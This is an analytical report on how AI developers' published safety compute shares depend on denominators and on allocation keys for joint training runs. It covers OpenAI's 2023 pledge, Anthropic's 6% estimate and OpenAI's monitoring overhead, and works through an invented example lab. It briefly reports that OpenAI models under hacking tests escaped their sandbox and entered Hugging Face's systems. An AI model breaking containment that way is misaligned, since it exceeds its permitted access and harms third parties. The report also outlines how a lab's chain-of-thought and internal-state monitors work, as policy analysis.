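# How an AI lab's reported safety compute share depends on the allocation key

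## What is a safety compute share, and why does it need an allocation key?

A safety compute share is the percentage of an AI developer's computing power that goes to making its models safe. Such figures have started to matter in policy. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation among three measurements the company wants the public to see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company's 6% estimate covered a single week. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that US law could set a minimum, perhaps 25% of all of a company's compute. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 6% is a share of AI research compute and the 25% is a share of all compute. Much of a developer's computing power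 also serves both safety and capability, so somebody has to decide how much of it to count as safety.

### Compute and the runs that use it

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, defines compute as specialized chips, plus the data centers and electricity that run them. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) working for one hour. Four thousand chips running for a day use 96,000 GPU-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for two Chinese companies. At that price, the day costs between $144,000 and $288,000. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them to a common standard. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives totals in H100-equivalents, the number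 of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

Some of this compute serves customers, who use finished models to answer questions and write code. The compute used to research, train and evaluate models is R&D compute. It consists of runs, each of which is one job that occupies a set of chips from start to finish. Four kinds of run matter here.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds a model an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. After enough passages about France, the model assigns a high probability to "Paris" following "The capital of France is". The developer is not yet training the model to be careful or polite.

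Post-training turns the raw predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In a typical programming exercise, the model writes a function, and a test program runs it and gives a reward if it passes.

Evaluation measures a model without changing its weights. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute grades models on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert.

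Research experiments are the tests researchers run before they commit to a big training run. A team might train ten small models on ten mixtures of code and prose to see which mixture teaches programming fastest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and the tests then run on compute. Epoch AI distinguishes these "derisking runs" from the final training run, which produces the version a company releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and the like.

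You can't tell from a company's hardware how it divides its compute among these activities, because the same chips can test a model for dangerous knowledge on Monday and serve customers on Tuesday. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of who should pay for extra safety work, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool."

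### The fraction

Written out, the definition is short:

**Safety share = compute attributed to safety ÷ a stated total of compute**

Anyone who reports a safety share has made three choices, announced or not.

A safety compute share depends partly on what counts as safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a fairly standard list: alignment (getting a model to aim at what its developers want), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings), and tests of how models behave. The AI Futures Project also includes compute that companies use while a model is running, for instance on better monitoring. Even with the standard list, it can be unclear whether some work counts. AISI's hacking tasks bear on safety because a model that can break into networks is dangerous, but a developer could run the same tasks to find out whether its new model is a better programmer.

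Another is the denominator. Gan starts from a hypothetical lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research is 5% of the lab's total compute, but about 9% (5/55) if the denominator excludes serving customers.

The remaining problem is the numerator, because some runs serve both safety and capability. Compute in runs that serve only one purpose is traceable compute. For example, a team that trains a small model to lie, in order to practice detecting its lies, uses compute only for safety, while the team comparing mixtures of code and prose uses it only for capability. Runs that serve both purposes are joint runs, and their compute is joint compute. An allocation key is the rule that divides compute serving several purposes among those purposes. Without one, the numerator has no definite value, even if the developer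 has carefully defined safety and stated its total compute.

### Why joint runs arise

The allocation problem doesn't come up in Gan's basic accounts, because every unit of compute goes to exactly one use and the shares for capability research, safety research and customers add up to one. This simplification is sensible for a model about who should give up compute, and Gan later considers safety work that also advances capability, but actual training runs are harder to assign to a single use.

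*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a reinforcement-learning stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Suppose one batch of tasks in such a stage contains a chemistry problem, a broken program and a request for help making a nerve agent. The grader rewards a correct solution, a working repair and a refusal. The training software then combines the results into a single update to the model's weights, so there is no record of which GPU-hours went toward teaching the model chemistry and which went toward teaching it to refuse.

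The developer could count the dangerous requests in the batch, find that they make up, say, 5% of the tasks, and attribute 5% of the GPU-hours to safety. That rule is reasonable, but it is already an allocation key, and counting words or chip time per task would have given a different percentage. The count also leaves out training on other tasks that safety depends on. To refuse the nerve agent request and still answer a pharmacology student, a model has to tell the two apart, and it does so using chemistry it learned elsewhere in training. Some tasks can't be sorted into safety and non-safety at all. A good answer about securing a hospital's network, for example, has to be technically competent without becoming an attack manual.

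Pretraining raises the same difficulty more starkly. A harmless assistant has to be built on a language model, so its safety training depends on the pretraining run. Yet the developer would presumably have paid for that run even without a safety team. One difference between allocation keys is whether they classify compute by what depends on it or by why the developer paid for it.

Research can be joint as well. A reward model scores another model's answers during post-training, and a better one can improve both honesty and coding. Work on reward models is therefore a standard example of dual-purpose research, which advances both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will probably be a mixture, and doubts that a regulator could separate the parts. It would prefer to ignore purpose and count compute toward the legal minimum if the company published the results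 and, with some exceptions, the code. The minimum might start at 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. This may well work as an enforcement rule, but the resulting percentage would measure compute used for published research rather than compute attributed to safety.

Better record-keeping alone doesn't show how much compute went to safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log each workload with its GPU-hours and details such as the chip type, the user, the model and the data. One sample entry is an R&D job of 96,000 GPU-hours, including the name of the training script. An auditor could check every field and still not know how much of the job was for safety. The scheme sorts workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities in a separate step, which requires a rule that can't be derived from the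 log.

### A miniature example

Suppose a developer uses 2 units of compute on safety-only runs, 8 on capability-only runs and 10 on joint runs, for a total of 20. Everyone agrees on these amounts and on what safety means.

If none of the joint compute counts as safety, the share is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If half of it counts, the numerator is 2 + 5 and the share is 35%. If all of it counts, the share is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. In general, if a fraction *k* of the joint compute counts as safety,

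**Safety share = (2 + 10*k*) ÷ 20**

and *k* can be anything from 0 to 1. The gap between the lowest and highest answers is 50 percentage points, which is simply the joint compute as a share of the total. More precise measurement of the chips would not narrow it.

Suppose instead that the developer changes how it uses its compute, doubling safety-only compute from 2 units to 4 by taking 2 units from capability-only runs. For any fixed *k*, the share rises by 10 percentage points. Moving *k* from zero to one half raises it by 25 points without giving any researcher more compute. An outsider who sees only the percentages before and after can't tell whether the developer changed its compute use or changed *k*.

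The example is deliberately exaggerated, with half of all compute in joint runs. Lab A, the invented developer used in the fuller calculations, has 26 of its 100 units of R&D compute in joint runs.

### Keys in ordinary accounting

Accountants have long dealt with this kind of problem when dividing shared costs. Suppose a design studio and an accountancy firm rent a floor together for $6,000 a month. The studio takes up two-thirds of the space but has only 4 of the 12 people. Its share of the rent is $4,000 if they split it by floor area and $2,000 if they split it by headcount. Floor area reflects how much of the building each firm occupies, while headcount reflects how many people use the kitchen, lifts and meeting rooms. Both methods are sensible, and the lease doesn't specify which to use.

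Multinational companies do the same on a larger scale when they charge their subsidiaries for shared services, and tax authorities check the results. Under OECD guidelines, as summarized by the accountancy network Kreston, direct costs go to the activity that caused them, much as traceable compute does. Indirect costs, which benefit several activities, must be divided on a "reasonable and consistent basis", and the usual keys are sales revenue, headcount or some measure of usage. The European Union's Joint Transfer Pricing Forum (JTPF) treats pooling shared costs and dividing them with keys as the normal arrangement for routine services. The accounting chapter *Malaysia–Singapore Allocation Keys* notes that more than one key may be viable and appropriate.

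The analogy breaks down in one respect that I think matters a good deal for safety shares.

The two tenants check each other's use of the key because whatever one saves, the other pays. Tax authorities on either side of a border have the same reason to object to a bad key. Inside an AI developer, no one pays more when 5 units move from the capability column to the safety column, so no one has this reason to object, and the move makes the company look more careful.

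### What makes a key defensible

A key is defensible if the developer can state a rationale for it and apply it consistently, and did not choose it for the share it produces.

All three answers in the miniature example can have a rationale. A developer that counts none of the joint compute can argue that it would have done those runs anyway, so safety added no compute. Counting half treats the two purposes equally where there is no evidence for favoring either. Counting all of it is harder to defend, but it does show how much compute the safety work relied on. Capability work relied on the joint runs too, so by the same rule its share is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%, and the two shares add up to 150%. This rationale therefore doesn't support reporting the 60% without the 90%.

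Consistency means treating similar runs the same way across teams and years. Suppose a developer first divides joint compute in proportion to its traceable compute. That ratio is 2 to 8, so safety gets 2 of the 10 joint units and the share is 20%. A year later, with exactly the same runs, the developer switches to an even split and announces 35%. Either key is acceptable by itself, but the apparent growth comes entirely from switching between them.

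A developer's motive for choosing a key is the hardest part for outsiders to check. The developer can make this easier by publishing the key before the period it covers and by keeping it even if the resulting share is embarrassing.

People who write AI regulations have run into similar requirements. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a classification that reasonable experts would largely agree on and that companies can't evade by relabeling their projects. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect metric, so they deliberately err toward classifying work as capabilities, which they consider the smaller mistake. This stated rationale suits a rule meant to limit capabilities research. They also point out that calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity would be much simpler and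 pass all their tests. Every developer's safety share would then be zero. They reject this definition because they want companies to be able to spend the remaining compute on safety.

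## Which safety compute percentages have been published, and what did each measure?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety effort 20% of the compute it had secured by a particular date. In August 2026 it announced that monitoring its riskiest work would add about 20% to the compute used for that work. A month later, Anthropic estimated that safety research used 6% of its R&D compute during one week. Because these are percentages of different totals, they don't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety as Anthropic.

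### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

OpenAI made the pledge when it announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Over four years, OpenAI would give the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". The words "to date" fix the denominator at what the company had secured by July 2023, so any compute it secured later would not increase the amount pledged. People often shorten the pledge to "20% of OpenAI's compute", which would have been a much bigger promise.

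It is less clear how the 20% applied across the four years. In a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

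The choice changes the total by a factor of four. Suppose the compute secured came to 100,000 chips. At 20% every year, the effort has 20,000 chips for four years, or 80,000 chip-years. At 5% every year, it has 5,000 chips for four years, or 20,000 chip-years. The back-loaded schedule also comes to 20,000 chip-years, but the team might have 1,000 chips for the first three years and 17,000 in the fourth.

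According to the half-dozen people Kahn spoke to, the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023, by any way of counting. Its compute came from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request additional "flex" capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people, in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. One source, unlike the others, said the shortages began at the very start.

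If OpenAI's pledge was back-loaded, OpenAI could not strictly have broken it by May 2024, but this defense is weak because OpenAI had just dissolved the team that would have used the fourth year's compute. The defense is stronger if the pledge was never to that team. OpenAI took this position in the summer of 2024, when it told a group of US senators that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company.

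This changes the numerator. A team has a compute budget, so its share can be measured from compute records without an allocation key. "Safety efforts across the company" include evaluations, parts of post-training and research that also makes models more capable, and OpenAI would have to decide how much of each to count. In the statement Kahn describes, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. That emphasis made the decision harder, because testing a model that is about to become a product is among the hardest safety work to separate from ordinary development.

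### What a fifth of the 2023 compute comes to

OpenAI didn't say how many chips the pledge covered, but outside estimates allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These totals include research, training and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the estimates start from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for each year, which was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts. Electrical capacity roughly tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, as expected if newer chips do more work per watt.

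A fifth of the 2023 stock is 20,600 H100-equivalents, and a twentieth is 5,150. If those amounts stay fixed while the company grows, their share of its compute shrinks quickly:

| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | Share if the effort gets 20,600 every year | Share if it gets 5,150 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | about 1.7 million | 1.2% | 0.3% |

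So OpenAI could have fully kept the more generous version of its promise while using just over 1% of its compute for it by the end of 2025. A commitment to 20% of its current compute, updated as it grew, would have required about 340,000 H100-equivalents by then, more than sixteen times as much.

The 20,600 figure is uncertain. It relies on Epoch AI's first estimate, which is for December 2023, but OpenAI made the pledge in July. If OpenAI's compute was already growing fourfold a year, as it did over the next two years, the company had only about half as much in July, and a fifth of that would be roughly 10,000. The figure could also be too low, because "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. If those contracts already covered everything the company was running at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000. OpenAI never said which it meant, and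 the two results differ by a factor of more than seven, even before considering what counts as safety.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the effort had actually received much less, 1–2%. The size of the shortfall depends on which total that percentage refers to. If it refers to the end-2023 stock, the effort received between 1,030 and 2,060 H100-equivalents, less than even the 5,150 required by the 5%-a-year version. If it refers to the end-2024 stock, the effort received between 3,860 and 7,720. That is still far below 20,600, but the range includes 5,150, so it is debatable whether OpenAI was behind on the least demanding even schedule.

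If the pledge covers safety work across the company, the target looks easy to hit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers, which leaves about 850,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of the year. 20,600 H100-equivalents is 2.4% of that. If all safety work across the company took up more than 2.4% of R&D compute, OpenAI was above the pledged level by then, even on the reading that requires the full fifth every year. Counting a modest share of joint runs as safety work might be enough to exceed 2.4%. OpenAI could therefore have broken the pledge if it promised compute to a specific team, but comfortably kept it if it promised compute for safety work in general. Checking whether it kept the broader promise requires an allocation key.

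### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's 6% figure, published on September 17, 2026, measures compute already used, so it avoids the problems with schedules. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is true of chips and hours, but the 6% also depends on which jobs counted as safety research, which is harder to verify.

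The denominator is the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between July 13 and July 20, 2026. Because this covers only one week, a single large training run could account for most of it. R&D compute is also easy to confuse with total compute. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a careful Korean summary, describes the metric as safety research's share of total compute in one column of a table and gives the 6% as a share of AI R&D compute in the next. If Anthropic used half its compute to serve customers and the other half for R&D, 6% of R&D compute would be 3% of total compute.

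IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the most useful account of the numerator. Anthropic did not count work that advances both capability and safety as safety research. It also left out the compute for its safeguard classifiers, which check customer traffic for misuse. The company called the estimate conservative for both reasons.

In the notation of the miniature example, Anthropic set *k*, the fraction of joint compute that counts as safety, to zero. If joint work took up *J* percent of its R&D compute that week, then under any other value of *k*

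**Safety share = 6% + *k* × *J*%**

An even split would have produced 11% with *J* at 10 and 26% with *J* at 40. IT之家 gives no value for *J*, so a reader knows the bottom of the range, 6%, but not the top.

The omission of the classifiers is different because they run while customers are using the product, so their compute presumably falls outside R&D compute. Adding it only to the numerator would count compute that the denominator excludes. The total would also have to include the compute used to serve customers, and since that is a lot of compute, the resulting share could be higher or lower than 6%.

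A good practical argument for setting *k* to zero is that Anthropic then only has to draw one boundary, around work that is purely for safety. It doesn't need to decide whether a pretraining run is joint or purely for capability, because none of the run's compute counts as safety in either case. Dean and Larsen's proposal for audited disclosures likewise counts mixed work as capabilities.

The reported share then depends heavily on where the one remaining boundary is drawn. For example, a lab that uses 60 of its 1,000 units of weekly R&D compute for safety research has a safety share of 6%. If 20 of those 60 units go to an interpretability project whose tools also help engineers find out why a training run went wrong, moving the project into the joint category lowers the share to 4%, even though the research hasn't changed. A strict enough reviewer could reclassify a good deal of safety research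 this way, since understanding a model better tends to help with everything else people want from it.

Park says outsiders would need two things to verify Anthropic's compute figure. These are the category definitions, published alongside the result, and a rerun of the classifier on a random subsample. So an automated classifier, unrelated to the safeguard classifiers, presumably sorted the jobs into categories. A rerun would show whether it sorts the same jobs the same way twice, but outsiders would also need the definitions to judge whether the categories are sensible.

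The report mentions only the classifiers and the joint work as omissions, so it is also unclear whether the percentage includes Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. IT之家 reports that the company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and that a real-time system had blocked about 0.002% of the actions. Monitoring at that scale takes compute, but it is neither safety research in the usual sense nor screening of customer traffic.

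Anthropic warned against reading too much into the percentage because safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models. That seems fair, since a group that spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception may use a lot of skilled labor and hardly any compute. A rise in the share also wouldn't necessarily mean better safety research, because a company can raise it by choosing safety projects that use more compute over better ones.

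### The disputed 12%

Published accounts disagree about what the 12% figure reported alongside the 6% measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D made up about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, while IT之家 and Park both say safety research made up 12% of AI-led R&D.

If safety is 6% of all R&D compute and 12% of the AI-led part, then the AI-led part is at most half of the total, because 12% of anything larger would exceed 6%. If the AI-led part were a quarter of the total, safety would take up 3 of its 25 percentage points and 3 of the remaining 75, or 4% of the compute for work that people led. AI-led research at Anthropic would then devote three times as large a share of its compute to safety as the rest. On EconoTimes' reading, the 12% isn't a safety figure, so none of these conclusions follow.

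Two of the three accounts support the safety reading of the 12%, which makes that reading slightly more likely. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and the agents' current share would be the natural baseline to publish for such a limit. Anthropic's own wording is a better source than these accounts for what the 12% measures. The accounts agree on the 6%.

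### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI's second 20% figure is unrelated to the first and comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an announcement published on August 18, 2026. The month before, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and expanded its monitoring.

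The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) describes a system in which monitors read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, while classifiers check the model's internal state. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can page staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time. The system runs additional models alongside the one being monitored, so the compute it needs rises with the amount of activity to check.

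OpenAI put the compute for this monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights. It also happens during training, whenever a model attempts a task in reinforcement learning. The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, plus all inference with Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

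The 20% is therefore an overhead rate. A family that tips 20% in restaurants doesn't spend 20% of its income on tips, and to find out what it does spend, you need to know how often it eats out. For OpenAI, the missing number is the proportion of its compute under monitoring, and The Next Web notes that the company didn't give it. Call that proportion *m*, measured against all compute other than the monitors themselves. Then

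**Monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2*m* ÷ (1 + 0.2*m*)**

If a tenth of OpenAI's compute, excluding the monitors, was inference under monitoring, the monitors took about 2% of the total. If half was, they took about 9%. Even in the impossible case where all of it was, their share would stay below 20%, at 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%, because the monitors add to the total.

Monitoring is only part of OpenAI's safety compute, since the announcement covers alignment research under a separate heading. A full safety share would also include that research, the safety evaluations and some part of the joint runs. The 20% can't be used as an upper or lower bound on that total.

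An overhead rate can also fall without making a company less safe. If OpenAI's engineers built a monitor that caught just as much with half the compute, the rate would drop from 20% to 10%. A company could also keep the rate at 20% while quietly narrowing the range of runs it monitors. Outsiders can therefore learn at least as much from the description of what the monitoring covers as from the percentage.

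The figure is also hard to compare with Anthropic's. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's monitoring cost reflects internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it, so this compute probably belongs in R&D. The classifiers omitted from Anthropic's figure monitor customers. Counting OpenAI's monitors but not Anthropic's classifiers would compare the companies on different activities, and excluding both would ignore much of what each does to stop a model from causing harm.

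### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For the other large developers, outside estimates provide part of the denominator for a safety share but no numerator. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about 615,000. These totals again combine research, training and serving customers, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much went to safety.

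Even if one of these companies announced its safety compute in chips, outsiders would find it hard to convert that number into a percentage. Google and Meta use their enormous fleets for many things besides their AI labs, and it isn't clear how much the labs get. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the lab reported 50,000 H100-equivalents of safety compute, its share could be anywhere from 2% to 5%.

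Percentages and quantities can also rank companies differently. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of it went to R&D, as at OpenAI, and the 6% from the following July already applied, safety research would have used about 36,000 H100-equivalents, well above the 20,600 in OpenAI's 20% pledge. Both assumptions are guesses, but Anthropic's figure would still be larger if they were somewhat inaccurate.

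Publication counts are available for some of these labs. For example, *safety blogs* used a language model to sort the titles of posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by whether they concerned safety. Such counts measure output, not compute, so a paper that needed no chips counts as much as one that used thousands of them for a month.

| | OpenAI's pledge (July 2023) | Anthropic's estimate (September 2026) | OpenAI's monitoring cost (August 2026) |
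|---|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 20% | 6% | About 20% |
| **Numerator** | Compute for the Superalignment effort; later, by OpenAI's account, safety efforts across the company | Safety research, without safeguard classifiers | Compute that the monitors use |
| **Denominator** | Compute "secured to date" in July 2023 | AI R&D compute | Inference compute under monitoring |
| **Period** | Four years, on no stated schedule | July 13–20, 2026 | None; a rate for as long as the monitoring runs |
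| **Key for joint runs** | None stated; unnecessary for a team's budget, necessary for a company-wide total | Joint work counts as zero | None needed for the monitors |
| **Disclosed** | The percentage, the cutoff date and the number of years | The percentage, the denominator, the week and the treatment of joint work | The rate and the kinds of work it covers |
| **Not disclosed, or not in published accounts** | The number of chips, the schedule and whether "secured" includes undelivered chips | The amount of joint work | The proportion of all compute under monitoring |

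## What is in the example portfolio, and how realistic is it?

Comparing allocation keys requires a complete breakdown of one developer's compute, which the published percentages don't provide, so this report uses an invented developer, Lab A. One unit is 1% of Lab A's R&D compute. If Lab A spent as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024, a unit would cost about $50 million.

| Line | Units | What it contains | Type |
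|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining | 12 | The pretraining run behind the model that Lab A releases | Joint |
| Post-training | 8 | The training that turns that model into an assistant, including reinforcement learning | Joint |
| Capability evaluations | 3 | Tests of how well models write code, solve problems and so on | Capability-only |
| Safety evaluations | 3 | Tests for dangerous knowledge, deception and weak safeguards | Safety-only |
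| Capability experiments | 64 | Trial runs, artificial training data and unreleased models, all meant to make later models more capable | Capability-only |
| Dual-purpose research | 6 | Research that advances both purposes, such as work on reward models | Joint |
| Dedicated safety research | 4 | Alignment and interpretability research | Safety-only |
| **R&D compute** | **100** | | |
| Serving customers | 95 | Finished models answering customers' requests | Neither; outside R&D |
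| Safeguard classifiers | 5 | Models that check those requests and answers for misuse | Safety-only; outside R&D |
| **All compute** | **200** | | |

Within R&D, safety-only runs take up 7 units, capability-only runs 67 and joint runs 26. Real work doesn't fit these categories so neatly. Experiments on filtering training data, for instance, can make a model both safer and more capable, and some of them would probably be counted among the 64 units of capability experiments. If a tenth of those units were really joint, Lab A's joint compute would rise from 26 to 32.4 units.

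### The final training run

Final pretraining and post-training together use 20% of Lab A's R&D compute. Denain and Wu put the same two stages at 9.6% of R&D compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, so Lab A is near the top of the range. Denain and Wu could make their comparison because MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, listed on the stock market in January 2026.

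The numerator and denominator of the OpenAI fraction are both rough. For the denominator, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, with projections for the rest of the year. OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, after spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so research compute for 2024 cost $2 billion and all R&D compute $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total was $6 billion and final runs were 8% of it.

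The numerator is about $500 million, and GPT-4.5 was probably the largest item. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and the high values give nearly $1.2 billion. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but final runs could easily have been 7% or 15% of OpenAI's R&D compute.

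For MiniMax and Z.ai the denominator is better, because both companies had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu then estimated how many calculations it took to train each released model and converted them into dollars:

**Cost of a run = calculations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization) × price of chip time**

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ calculations on chips that can do 989 trillion a second needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Utilization is much lower in reinforcement learning, but it isn't clear how much lower. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving the utilization doubles the estimated cost, so this uncertainty matters for any company that does a lot of reinforcement learning.

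MiniMax's 22.6% also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's estimate for it ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle value of $18 million is about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not any hardware it owns.

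So, at least by spending, a final-run share nearer 10% would be more realistic for a leading developer than Lab A's 20%. If final runs took 10 units and dual-purpose research still took 6, joint compute would be 16 units. Counting all of it as safety, rather than none, would then raise the reported safety share by 16 percentage points instead of 26.

Final runs' share of spending may understate their share of calculations, though, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If a dollar buys twice as many calculations in final runs as in experiments, final runs that take 10% of the spending do about 18% of the calculations. Denain and Wu also expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so it's hard to say whether Lab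 A's 20% suggests a company behind the frontier.

Within the final run, Lab A's post-training uses two-thirds as much compute as its pretraining. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as many calculations as training the underlying model. Because of lower utilization, reinforcement learning needs a bit over twice as much chip time per calculation as pretraining, using the middle of the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text. At that rate, 30% as many calculations take almost 70% as much chip time. Lab A therefore matches the top of the 2024 range, which seems reasonable because developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning.

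### R&D and customers

Lab A uses half its compute for R&D and half for its product. That matches Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI in 2025, but the other available figures, from Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate and Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, lean toward R&D:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
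| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| Lab A | 100 units | 100 units | 50% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of providing the service, and Epoch AI treated all of that cost as compute.

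Anthropic's 2026 prospectus provides newer totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute was the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter, at $5.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found in the updated filing that it was $9.9 billion in the third quarter. According to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, this expense includes more than serving customers, so it doesn't give the split directly.

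You can still work out which splits are plausible. If compute is the only cost of serving customers, then

**Customers' share of compute spending = revenue per dollar of compute × (1 − gross margin)**

Anthropic earned roughly 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). With the reported 40% margin, serving customers accounted for about 42% of compute spending, close to the table's 40% for the whole year. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue had risen to $1.72 per dollar of compute. A 40% margin would then put the customers' share at 103%, which is impossible, so the margin must have risen. The customers' share would be 69% at a 60% margin, 52% at 70%, and 34% at 80%. Lab A's even split corresponds to a margin of about 71%. That is within the 40% to 80% range that Epoch AI considers in its calculations about Anthropic,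 but other margins in that range give quite different splits.

Dollars are also a poor measure of compute here. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic as saying that $5 billion of the third-quarter total was for short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. That half of the spending therefore bought less than half of the chips, and the split of chip time between researchers and customers depends on which group used the expensive ones.

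OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the press, are less helpful. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of the company's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, but that doesn't show what the chips were used for. It's also unclear whose compute to count, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's high estimate of the compute Microsoft uses for this is about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If half of OpenAI's own compute went to R&D, including Microsoft's would lower the R&D share to 40%.

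### Safety material in post-training

Some allocation keys divide a training run's compute according to its training data, so the example needs two more assumptions about Lab A. Safety material makes up 15% of its post-training examples but only 5% of the tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

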